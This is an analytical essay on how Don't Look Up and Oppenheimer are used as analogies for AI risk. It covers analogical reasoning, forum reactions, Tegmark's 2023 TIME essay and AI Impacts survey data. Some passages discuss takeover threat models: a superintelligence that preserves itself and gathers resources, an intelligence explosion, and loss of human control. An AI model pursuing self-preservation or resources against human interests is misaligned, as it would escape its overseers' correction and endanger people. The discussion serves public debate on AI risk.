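# Oppenheimer and Don't Look Up as analogies for AI risk

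## The two films and how an analogy works as an argument

*Don't Look Up* (2021) and *Oppenheimer* (2023) are films that people often use as comparisons when they argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), though neither is about AI. Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* is a satire about a comet on course for Earth and the leaders who fail to stop it. Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* is a biographical drama about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The *comet comparison* is the claim that society treats the risk from AI the way the characters in *Don't Look Up* treat the comet. The *bomb comparison* is the claim that building advanced AI resembles building the first atomic bombs.

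Both claims are mostly about AI more capable than the systems in use when people first made the claims, and discussions of them often use a few terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster from which civilisation recovers does not count, however terrible.

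### The comet

In *Don't Look Up*, Kate Dibiasky, a doctoral student in astronomy, discovers a comet. Her adviser, Randall Mindy, calculates that it will hit Earth in about six months and is large enough to cause a mass extinction. The stated chance of impact is 99.78%. The head of NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office checks the result and takes the two astronomers to the White House, where President Janie Orlean complains about how many end-of-the-world meetings she has had to attend. She proposes to "sit tight and assess". The astronomers then go on a morning television show whose hosts like to keep bad news light. Dibiasky loses her temper on air, and the public hardly reacts.

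Orlean acts only when she needs to distract voters from a scandal over her Supreme Court nominee. She announces a mission to deflect the comet with nuclear weapons. The rockets launch successfully, but she calls them back because Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire and one of her main donors, has found that the comet contains trillions of dollars' worth of rare-earth elements. He wants to break it up and collect the pieces from the ocean, using his company's technology, which no outside scientists have reviewed.

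By now the public has split between people who fear the comet, people who expect jobs from mining it and people who deny it exists. Once the comet is visible in the sky, the astronomers campaign under the slogan "Just Look Up" and the president answers with "Don't Look Up". A joint Russian, Indian and Chinese deflection mission explodes at takeoff, and Isherwell's attempt fails too. He and Orlean leave on a spaceship. Mindy turns down a place on board so he can spend the last evening with his family and friends, and the comet strikes.

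McKay has said openly that the comet stands for climate change. In *'Don't Look Up' director Adam McKay talks comets, climate change* (Gohd, 2021), he described the film as a "Clark Kent level disguise for the climate crisis", meaning one that is easy to see through. The idea came from the journalist David Sirota, who remarked to him that the thin press coverage of climate change was like an asteroid heading for Earth while no one cared. McKay told The New Republic in December 2021 that the cancelled mission refers to the late 1970s, when, by his account, oil companies knew about the climate crisis and seemed about to act until the profit motive stopped them.

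McKay also gave a broader description that matters more for what came later. In a January 2022 PBS NewsHour interview by Brangham, Davenport and Thoet, he said the film is "not really about the threat. It's about our reaction to it." Viewers had already applied the story to COVID-19 and the state of American democracy, and he thought both fitted. If the subject is the reaction, the comet can stand for almost any danger that experts announce and leaders neglect. McKay accepted one limit to the comparison with climate change. A comet has an arrival date and everyone can eventually see it, while climate change is slow and incremental, and he agreed that this difference helps explain why people have been so slow to respond to it.

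### The bomb

Nolan adapted his film from *American Prometheus*, a biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin. The film follows Oppenheimer from university physics in the 1930s into the Manhattan Project, the American programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves recruits him, and Oppenheimer proposes a new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists can try to build the weapon before Nazi Germany does. They continue despite an early fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. On 16 July 1945 they carry out the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, and three weeks later the United States bombs Hiroshima and then Nagasaki. Oppenheimer confesses his remorse to President Truman, who is irritated by it and tells Oppenheimer that the responsibility is not his.

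Much of the rest of the film is about how little say Oppenheimer keeps over the weapon. After the Soviet Union tests its own bomb in 1949, he favours arms talks over the far more powerful hydrogen bomb that his former colleague Edward Teller wants to build. This sets him against Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Strauss arranges a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, where the commission's lawyer goes through his old communist friendships and a lie he once told a security officer. The panel votes two to one to revoke the clearance, and his career as a government adviser ends. The film closes with a flashback to 1947, in which Oppenheimer tells Albert Einstein that the worldwide catastrophe they once feared is coming after all.

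The film dramatizes a real hearing. According to Mecklin (2023), who interviewed Nolan for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the records show that Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, rather than disloyalty, was key to the decision to revoke his security clearance. The US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated that decision in December 2022.

Nolan was more guarded than McKay about what his film was for. He told Mecklin that he does not make films to send a message and that he chose this story because it fascinated him. He then added that restating the danger of nuclear weapons was "absolutely part of the intention." He called Oppenheimer "the ultimate Rorschach test" and warned that anyone who claims simple answers to his story is ignoring parts of it. The two did not discuss AI in the conversation, though Nolan did in other interviews around the film's release.

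### How an analogy supports a conclusion

Whoever applies either film to AI has to supply the connection. Philosophers and psychologists call the familiar case in an analogy the *source* and the case under discussion the *target*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the argument in three steps: the source and target are alike in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; so, plausibly, the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion can be false even if the first two claims are true.

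The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard way to lay out such an argument in a 1966 book. The known similarities form the *positive analogy* and the known differences form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. These terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, because the rest is already known. Hesse put the source and target in two columns of a table. Similarities run across the table, and connections within each case run down the columns. She required the connections within each case to be causal. She also held that an analogy fails once someone shows that a property or cause essential to the source is missing from the target.

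In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) described analogy as a mental process. In her theory, a person who understands an analogy matches relations and largely ignores how the objects look. They pair each object in the source with whatever plays the same role in the target. If the source contains a further relation connected to the matched ones, they project it onto the target as a candidate inference. This inference is only a guess, and Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that it must fit the matched structure and must not contradict what is already known about the target.

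For example, a woman's car will not start after two months unused. The battery has run down, so she charges it and the car starts. In spring, her petrol lawnmower will not start after standing idle all winter, and she decides to charge its battery. The car is the source and the mower is the target. Both have engines and both stood idle, which is the positive analogy. One carries passengers and the other cuts grass, which belongs to the negative analogy and makes no difference here. She does not yet know whether the mower's battery is flat, so that belongs to the neutral analogy. A single causal chain supports her conclusion: standing idle drains a battery, and a drained battery cannot turn an engine.

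Now suppose that the mower starts with a pull cord and has no battery. The argument fails, even though every other similarity remains. It would still fail if we learned that the same firm made both machines, or that both are green. But petrol goes stale in an idle tank in both cars and mowers, so a conclusion about the fuel would still hold.

Counting similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy, and matching as many relations as possible is unreliable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Gentner's theory based on microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes. Those lakes are structurally more like present-day Mars than like the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but ancient Mars was the more promising place for life because cold makes life less likely. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test that avoids this problem. The person making the argument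 must first say how the known similarities are connected, in the source, to the further feature being inferred. They must then have reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

By that test, one film can support some conclusions much better than others. The claim that politicians who depend on donors will delay acting on warnings about AI needs a link between incentives and delay, and both the film and the real situation have politicians and donors. The claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless someone stops it needs much more. It would need evidence about AI equivalent to the comet's calculated orbit, which the film cannot provide because its 99.78% chance of impact was made up for the script.

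A satire is an odd source for an analogy. A screenwriter invented the relations in it, so they count as evidence only as far as they also hold in real life, in climate politics for example. The bomb comparison has a stronger basis, since the Manhattan Project happened. But Nolan told Mecklin that he wanted a subjective script, from Oppenheimer's point of view, so an argument that rests on the film may not fit the historical record. Differences from AI need the same care. The scientists at Los Alamos worked for a government at war, while most leading AI developers work for companies. That could defeat an argument about who gives the orders without affecting one about scientists' remorse.

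### Illustration, argument and call to act

People often use these films to illustrate a point rather than to prove one. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* separates the didactic function of an analogy, giving a compact and evocative image of something complex, from its argumentative function, supporting belief in a new property of the target. A writer who compares a flippant television interview about AI with the morning show in *Don't Look Up* is giving readers an image. Even if the comparison is apt, it is not evidence that the AI warning was correct.

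When the comparison does serve as an argument, it matters how strong a conclusion the speaker draws from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from analogies that only show an idea to be worth investigating. Charles Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals in roughly the second way. He wrote that the analogy helped to make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against the facts. Similarly, a listener might agree that AI deserves a serious look because qualified people have raised an alarm, without accepting any particular estimate of the danger.

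A film can also serve as a call to act. McKay used Don't Look Up this way when he told The New Republic that people would have to start chaining themselves to refinery gates. However, he told Gohd that he did not expect the film to change minds much and would be happy if viewers saw the distractions and the profit motive a little better. A call to act, unlike an illustration, depends on the premise that the action would help. The protesters in the film have a strong case because the president had started a deflection mission and then cancelled it. Someone who applies the film's slogan to AI needs to explain what corresponds to that mission.

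### Two comparisons among many

People have compared AI to many things besides comets and bombs. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. The list includes brains, aliens, "stochastic parrots", electricity, slaves and pollution. It also includes nuclear weapons, as an example of a critical strategic asset. Comets are not on the list, perhaps because the comet comparison describes the people who hear the warning more than it describes AI.

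Maas is mainly concerned that each analogy steers policy. People who think of AI as a product reach for product safety rules, while the nuclear comparison draws attention to races between states and to proliferation. He does not claim that people cannot resist this influence. In a 2011 experiment he cites, most participants recommended law-and-order measures whether they read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus", but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to measures modelled on public health. Maas thinks a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and he advises asking which features it highlights and which it hides. Interest in the subject has since grown, and by November 2025 researchers had published dozens of papers on metaphors for AI (Making Science Public, 2025).

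Some comparisons may catch on partly because they are easy to recall, which has little to do with their merits. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015) that used popular films such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants who had seen the films received new scenarios with the same underlying structure as scenes in them, and had to produce a persuasive analogy. 70% used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Scientists, a secret laboratory and a race against a rival make *Oppenheimer* easy to recall in a conversation about AI, whether or not the underlying structure matches.

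Some researchers would rather avoid such comparisons. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that people do not understand it well enough to draw confident analogies. Under the usual guidelines for judging analogies, ignorance of either case weakens the argument. The objection applies more strongly to conclusions about how advanced AI systems will behave than to claims about how presidents, television hosts and company founders respond to a warning, because their behaviour has a long record.

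## 2021–2022: a climate satire is read as a film about existential risk

Some people took *Don't Look Up* for a film about existential risk before they had seen it. On 18 November 2021, five weeks before the film reached Netflix, Linch (2021) shared the trailer on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *Don't Look Up - a Netflix comedy about asteroid risk*. The forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom prioritize preventing human extinction. Going by the trailer alone, Linch could not think of a better fictional film about existential risks.

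Another user proposed an ending. After the comet had killed everyone, a caption would give the chance of extinction by comet or asteroid in the next century as about one in a million. Then the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord would appear in his office and read out his estimates for other dangers, some of them much higher. Linch worried that a crude popular version could make the subject look silly, as talk of *The Terminator* had done to work on AI safety. A third user came close to predicting how the comet comparison would be used, guessing that the film might simply let people say that others were reacting to some new risk just as the characters had.

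The film began streaming on 24 December. By 11 January, Wright had already listed existential risk in general among its familiar interpretations, alongside climate change and COVID-19 (*Don't Look Down!*, 2022). McKay had also come to see the film somewhat more broadly. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that he thought he was making a film directly about the climate until the pandemic stopped production for six months and he and his actors watched one scene after another come true.

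### A comet makes a poor stand-in for the climate

The journalist Matthew Yglesias made the fullest case for the wider reading in the first days of January 2022, in Slow Boring's *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*. He recommended the film as one about sudden catastrophes, and expected people who watched it as a climate film to be mostly annoyed. His main reason was that climate policy has no single solution that leaders are refusing to adopt. People who fully agree about the science still disagree about what to do. McKay and Yglesias both want a huge programme to take carbon out of the air, but a coalition of 350 groups that included Friends of the Earth had recently denounced the idea of "net-zero" emissions. Friends of the Earth also opposes nuclear power, a major source of carbon-free electricity. Even in states run by Democrats, people who want solar panels on their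 roofs come into conflict with people who want to preserve historic buildings, and higher petrol taxes are unpopular with voters. Better knowledge of the science would not settle these disagreements, because cutting emissions requires people to change their lives now, largely for the sake of people who live later and in other countries.

Yglesias considered comets a simpler problem. NASA needs clear orders and a bigger budget to look for them, and nobody has to give up much. The hard part, he argued, is getting anyone to care. Threats that could end civilisation have to be rare, or we would not be here to discuss them, while ordinary politics is about things that happen all the time. No party is identified with such a threat, and anyone who talks about it a lot sounds weird. He expected that a candidate for Congress who named supervolcanoes as a top priority on a Sunday interview programme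 would be widely mocked. He was more shocked that COVID-19 had not changed this for pandemics. Experts had written a $60 billion biodefence plan and President Biden had endorsed it, yet Congress had left it out of a bipartisan infrastructure bill of nearly a trillion dollars.

Yglesias discussed comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics and biological weapons, but not AI. Half of his argument also applies to AI, because at the start of 2022 an AI catastrophe sounded weird, had no precedent and was not a partisan issue. The rest does not apply, because restraining AI would cost its developers and their customers a great deal. In that respect AI looks more like climate change than like an undiscovered comet.

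Writers who cared mainly about the climate noticed the misfit too. In Avidly's *A Comet is Not a Metaphor* (2022), Brian Connelly objected that a comet absolves humanity, because nobody caused it and stopping it would not require anyone to live differently, whereas global warming results from everyday life in industrial societies. Hiscott (2022), in *Laughing in the face of danger*, defended the climate reading but conceded that nobody set the comet on its course for profit, and that it kills everyone quickly while climate change reaches the people most responsible only gradually. Common Dreams (2022) compared global warming to being punched repeatedly in the face: the bruises are already there, there is no date after which all is lost, and stopping the punches always helps.

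Sirota, McKay's co-writer, did not dispute much of this. He told Hiar (2022), in *Meet the Bernie vet and comet hunter behind 'Don't Look Up'*, that a comet is not climate change and that the allegory was meant to draw attention to the biggest obstacles to action. That is a fair defence of a satire, but it does not answer Connelly's point, which also applies to AI because companies build it on purpose.

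Tyler Austin Harper had already mentioned AI in Slate in December. In *If You Think "Don't Look Up" Is Just an Allegory About Climate Change*, Harper (2021) accepted the climate allegory but warned that such readings can act like blinders. His list of extinction threats included climate change, tension between nuclear powers, "malevolent artificial intelligence", supervolcanoes, pandemics and comets, though he gave no argument for including AI. He argued that most such dangers get little study or money, and noted that the Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller budget than an average American McDonald's.

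Harper's remarks on the billionaire Isherwell matter more for later arguments about AI. In the version of his essay that Mother Jones republished, he praised McKay for not making Isherwell a cynic. Isherwell believes that the comet's metals will end poverty, and he takes offence at being called a businessman. Harper saw the same mixture in real technology billionaires, several of whom fund research on human extinction. He was glad that somebody does, but found it hard to separate their wish to save the species from their wish to profit. More than a year later, the physicist Max Tegmark applied the film directly to AI. By then, some of the people building AI had themselves warned about it.

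### What the forums wanted from the film

The film jokes about AI risk in passing when President Orlean, complaining about her end-of-the-world meetings, lists "rogue AI" among their topics. Reviewers on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, took the risk more seriously. Most of them brought up AI, some in a list with nuclear war and climate change and others at more length.

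Their most useful reading split the story in two. In the first half, people are slow to accept a warning, but they do launch the rockets. In the second, the comet's metals give Isherwell a reason to accept a higher chance of extinction in return for money. On this reading, AI resembles the second half because a company that builds AGI expects to get rich from the thing that creates the danger, a conflict of interest that Yglesias's comet lacked.

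The forum writers also wanted fiction about existential risk to make the wish to save everyone feel like something an ordinary person might have, and not to end on the moral that family is what really matters. Above all, they wanted the disaster to come from a coordination failure, in which people follow their own incentives and the result is terrible for all of them. Several thought McKay had failed at this, which disappointed them because he had managed it in *The Big Short*, his film about the 2008 financial crisis. Without Orlean and Isherwell, the Earth in *Don't Look Up* would probably survive, so a viewer who applied that lesson to AI might think it enough to put nicer people in charge. Not everyone thought the villains were so crude. One LessWrong reviewer found their failures a natural result of their incentives, and Harper had admired Isherwell as a character.

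Their other complaint was about the rockets. The scientists in the film give the cancelled mission an 81% chance of success. For AI, nobody had a remedy to cancel. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten put this well by trying the film on three dangers in turn:

| Danger | Do we know what to do? | Does the film explain why people fail to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, in outline | Badly |
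| Pandemics | Partly; experts still disagree on crucial points | About half right |
| AI | No, and the problem may be intractable | "uncannily accurate" |

These judgements come from one anonymous person, and another commenter immediately denied that anyone knows what to do about the climate. They are still a better guide to the comet comparison than most of the full-length reviews, because they separate the characters' behaviour from the problem the characters face. Some LessWrong users raised the more basic objection that astronomers in the film have confirmed the comet, whereas specialists were still arguing over whether AI could cause extinction.

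The mission that gives the film's protesters such a strong case is doubtful even for a comet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"*, John Schilling, who had once given a conference talk on the subject, worked out what it would take. With five years' warning, a global effort could reasonably hope to divert a comet of about that size. With six months, he allowed three months to build the hardware and two to fly it out, leaving one month before impact. Deflecting the comet that late would take at least 1,100 nuclear warheads, each on its own Falcon Heavy or equivalent rocket. The film's science adviser, Amy Mainzer, had asked for a longer interval for the same reason, but McKay kept six months because he thought a slower story would lose its tension.

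### Whom the viewer should believe

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had a different complaint. In *Movie Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he supposed that McKay had wanted to persuade people to believe experts, but pointed out that experts in the film often mislead the public. The head of NASA announces that there is nothing to worry about. Nobel laureates on Isherwell's payroll endorse his plan. Mindy, while he still hopes to change things from inside the government, appears in commercials that tell people they are safe. Dibiasky is the one scientist who keeps telling the truth, and she ends up out of graduate school and packing groceries. Alexander wrote that anyone who took the story literally should believe a supermarket worker who says that every scientist is lying. He applied this lesson to COVID-19, where officials vouched for a vaccine that a company was selling, and found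 that it gave people a reason to refuse the vaccine.

Alexander traced the muddle to two popular stories, both of which people sum up as "trust science". In one, a lone outsider has the evidence and the respectable institutions are corrupt or wrong. His example was *Erin Brockovich*, in which an activist exposes a company that is poisoning people. In the other, the institutions have the evidence and the outsiders are cranks. Both stories can be true, because they can be about different questions, but "trust science" doesn't help people decide which one applies to a particular case. Alexander thought the only thing McKay conveyed consistently was that the question is easy. By the end of the film, the comet hangs in the sky above a crowd chanting "Don't look up!" Alexander would rather have people practise on questions that divide intelligent people, such as when AGI will arrive.

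Many of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the film's moral. Some thought the film was about attention, and how even a simple problem cannot hold anyone's interest for long. Others thought it was about failing institutions, or about a left-wing suspicion of everyone with power, especially those close to money. Alexander was partly convinced. He admitted that he was mostly arguing against people who interpreted the film too glibly, and that he could not fully prove such people existed. He still criticized the scientist Mindy's objection that Isherwell's plan has not gone through peer review, in which other researchers check a study before publication. Alexander and his commenters thought peer review was a very weak test, since studies of homeopathy and psychic powers have passed it.

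Wright's simpler answer was to assume that McKay meant what he put on screen. In his reading, the film's experts look untrustworthy because McKay thinks many elites deserve distrust, and Wright pointed out that the newspaper, the television presenters and the celebrities come off badly too. The film-makers' statements mostly support this reading. Sirota told Illing (2022), in *The real story of "Don't Look Up"*, that the film is a critique of elites and that ordinary people are their victims. McKay told the World Economic Forum that so-called experts had promised no downside to the Iraq War, predatory lending and free trade, and that he understood why people had stopped listening. He added that "we do need to trust the experts" on certain things, above all the climate.

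Wright therefore seems right about what McKay intended, but that does not answer Alexander's objection. McKay believes that experts have often misled the public and that the public must believe them about the climate, and a person can hold both views without contradiction. But the film offers no way to tell when experts are misleading the public and when they should be believed. Its viewers never need one, because they see Dibiasky find the comet and Mindy work out where it is going. They also watch Isherwell lose his temper at a technical question. A citizen in the same story would have seen two astronomers from Michigan disagreeing with NASA and several Nobel laureates. Checking the orbit would not have helped most people much. When Astral Codex Ten's commenters argued over whether an amateur could do it, one thought it would take a few hours of programming. Another answered that the average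 person could not follow the calculation, and that trusting somebody's software is much the same as trusting an expert.

In the interview with Illing, Sirota said governments and the media should win back trust by committing themselves not to lie. That would take years, and it does not tell anyone what to believe in the meantime. Alexander tried to address that problem later in January in *Bounded Distrust*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that biased sources still keep to rules about which falsehoods they will risk. A liberal who distrusts Fox News can believe it when it reports a mass shooting with live footage, because inventing one would go far beyond anything the channel has done. Similarly, experts may bury research they dislike, but they rarely join together to assert a specific claim they know is false, so a petition from climatologists counts as real evidence for human-caused warming.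 Alexander called judging sources this way a hard skill and did not blame people who lack it. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022) that the rules had largely held in 1995 and that a person might plausibly have believed in them in 2015, but that they had broken down by 2022. Even if Alexander was right, his method works best on definite claims that many people have already checked, unlike predictions about an AI system that nobody has built.

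## April 2023: Max Tegmark argues that AI is the comet

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), published in TIME on 25 April, uses McKay's film to defend the pause.

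Tegmark opens the essay by imagining that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. You might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. Yet half of AI researchers, he writes, give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation". He is worried about superintelligence whose goals differ from ours.

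Tegmark argues that, to be consistent, anyone who would act on a 10% risk from an asteroid should act on a 10% risk from AI. This argument does not depend on *Don't Look Up*. He uses the film to explain why people fail to act, and blames celebrity gossip, lobbyists, political expediency and "asteroid denial".

He also calls the film an even better parody of the reaction to AI than of the reaction to climate change. He doesn't argue for this separately, and it is only partly right. The film's sudden, total disaster and the company that hopes to profit from it suit AI better than climate change. But climate change is closer to McKay's comet than AI is in that scientists have measured the warming and agree about its cause, and people know in outline how to stop it.

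### Thirteen ways to deny an asteroid

Most of the essay is a list of thirteen replies that Tegmark says he hears about AI, each rewritten as a remark about an asteroid. Ten of them fall into five groups:

| Kind of reply | Tegmark's asteroid version | How he answers |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of the danger | There is no asteroid; it will stop, or almost stop, before it hits; we'll be fine if it hits; we have already taken precautions | Mostly with argument, some ridicule |
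| Delay | It won't hit us for a long time | With evidence |
| Distraction | Mentioning it distracts from more pressing problems; don't talk about it | With an analogy and a charge about motives |
| Profit | Don't deflect it, because it's valuable | With argument |
| Rivalry with China | Let's make it hit the U.S. first | Mostly with ridicule |

The other three are forms of fatalism: we deserve the asteroid, asteroids are the next stage of cosmic life, and the impact is inevitable. Tegmark gives each a few sentences.

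Tegmark argues hardest against denial. The simplest objection is that machines can never match human intelligence because it is something mysterious that exists only in brains, a view he calls "carbon chauvinism". He argues that intelligence is a matter of processing information, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. This is a real argument, but it answers a rather weak objection. Harrison Dupré, in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, noted that many experts doubt AGI will ever arrive or expect it to take a very long time, and did not find Tegmark's answer to them especially convincing.

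His main argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who made it in 1965. Suppose people build a machine that surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark adds that it could be fast, because people take years to develop each generation of technology, and AI working without them might take weeks or hours. One technical objection is that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) are badly suited to improving themselves quickly. Tegmark replies that Good never assumed the later machines would share the first one's design. He adds that better designs must be possible, because Einstein's brain outdid GPT-4 at physics while learning from much less data and running on 12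 watts.

Tegmark calls doubts about all this "superintelligence denial" and attributes them to salaries or cognitive bias. But in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the source of his own 10% figure, 46% of respondents thought a similar argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, 33% thought it likely, and 21% gave it about an even chance. With the field this divided, it would be odd to call the largest group deniers.

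Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, is an informed doubter. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he accepts that some systems can already improve parts of the machinery they learn with, but he sees no sign of a process that would keep going without people. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but still cannot get them to sustain one another. He also points out that present systems improve towards goals people have set, and asks what goal would have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

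Klainerman's comparison with cells is weak by Bartha's test, since Klainerman gives little reason to think that whatever makes the chemistry hard also makes software hard. The evidence for Tegmark's view has also grown stronger since 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI systems designing better AI systems was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently and now seems plausible. Klainerman may well be wrong, but he has looked at the evidence and given reasons, unlike the people in the film who chant "Don't look up!"

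Tegmark uses both argument and ridicule against people who think we would be fine alongside a superintelligence. He argues that people drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos, because they were cleverer and had other uses for the rhinos' habitat and horns. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and human extinction could be a side effect. He ridicules people who take comfort in the thought that AI cannot be conscious or have goals. He asks, in a joke that is also a sound counterexample, whether that would reassure you if a heat-seeking missile were chasing you.

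Tegmark responds to people who trust existing precautions by listing four things a cautious industry would have avoided with powerful AI, all of which companies had already done: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, giving the public a programming interface to it, and starting an arms race.

Tegmark mostly cites evidence to answer the argument that the danger is far off. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had joked in 2016 that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In response, Tegmark notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had shortened his estimate for the arrival of general-purpose AI from 20 to 50 years to 20 or less. He also cites a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and a forecasting site whose users expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. Harrison Dupré objected that the Microsoft paper was not peer-reviewed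 and read like marketing. Even so, Hinton's estimate has held up much better than Ng's comparison.

Tegmark's answer to the charge that talk of extinction is a distraction is weaker. He says he supports more work on bias, surveillance, job losses and many other harms, but argues that keeping quiet about extinction for their sake would be like keeping quiet about an asteroid because it distracts from climate change. This persuades only people who already believe the extinction risk is real, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, does not. She thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are happening now, of which the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600, and from the people who profit from them. Her disagreement with Tegmark is mostly about the odds, since whose argument is stronger depends on whether the chance of extinction really is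 10% or is negligible. Tegmark also suspects that companies keep quiet because they fear regulation and researchers because they fear funding cuts. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the quiet researchers are wrong about the risk.

Tegmark takes the argument from profit seriously and agrees that superintelligence might solve disease and poverty, but only if it is aligned. He quotes I. J. Good's condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

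Tegmark mostly scorns the argument about China. He reports it as "But China!" and doubts that a six-month pause would change who wins. He then says the race is probably a suicide race that only the machine can win. That follows if whoever builds superintelligence first is likely to lose control of it. But he offers very little to people who think the winner might keep control and who therefore have a reason to care who wins.

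### Half of AI researchers

The essay's opening relies on a number from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the summer of 2022, the group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

The question that best matches Tegmark's claim asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight percent gave the worst outcome at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero. The median was 5%. These figures describe the same answers, but "half of researchers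 see at least a 10% chance" sounds much more alarming than "the typical researcher sees a 5% chance".

AI Impacts also asked smaller, randomly chosen groups more direct questions. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. In the 2023 survey, a third group answered the first question for the next 100 years only.

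That survey was much larger. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals took part, 15% of those contacted. The results of the two surveys were:

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
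| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

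The median probability for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, although the first cannot be more probable because it is one case of the second. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific story feels more likely. The same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many respondents, so noise is now the less likely explanation.

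Tegmark's premise was roughly true of the people who replied to the survey. On the question he seems to have used, the share fell to 38% within months of his essay, and some campaigners have updated the figure they cite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, uses the 38% figure and states the condition attached to it. On two of the three more direct questions, the share is still about half.

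AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds well to the common criticism of the response rate. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so the median cannot be the result of worried people rushing to take part. Few people answered the direct questions in 2022 because random assignment kept those groups small, not because most people refused.

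The objection to the word "extinction" is harder to answer. AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction rather than other terrible outcomes, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The press was less careful, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls a run of headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Tegmark had also left out the other outcomes when he wrote "human extinction".

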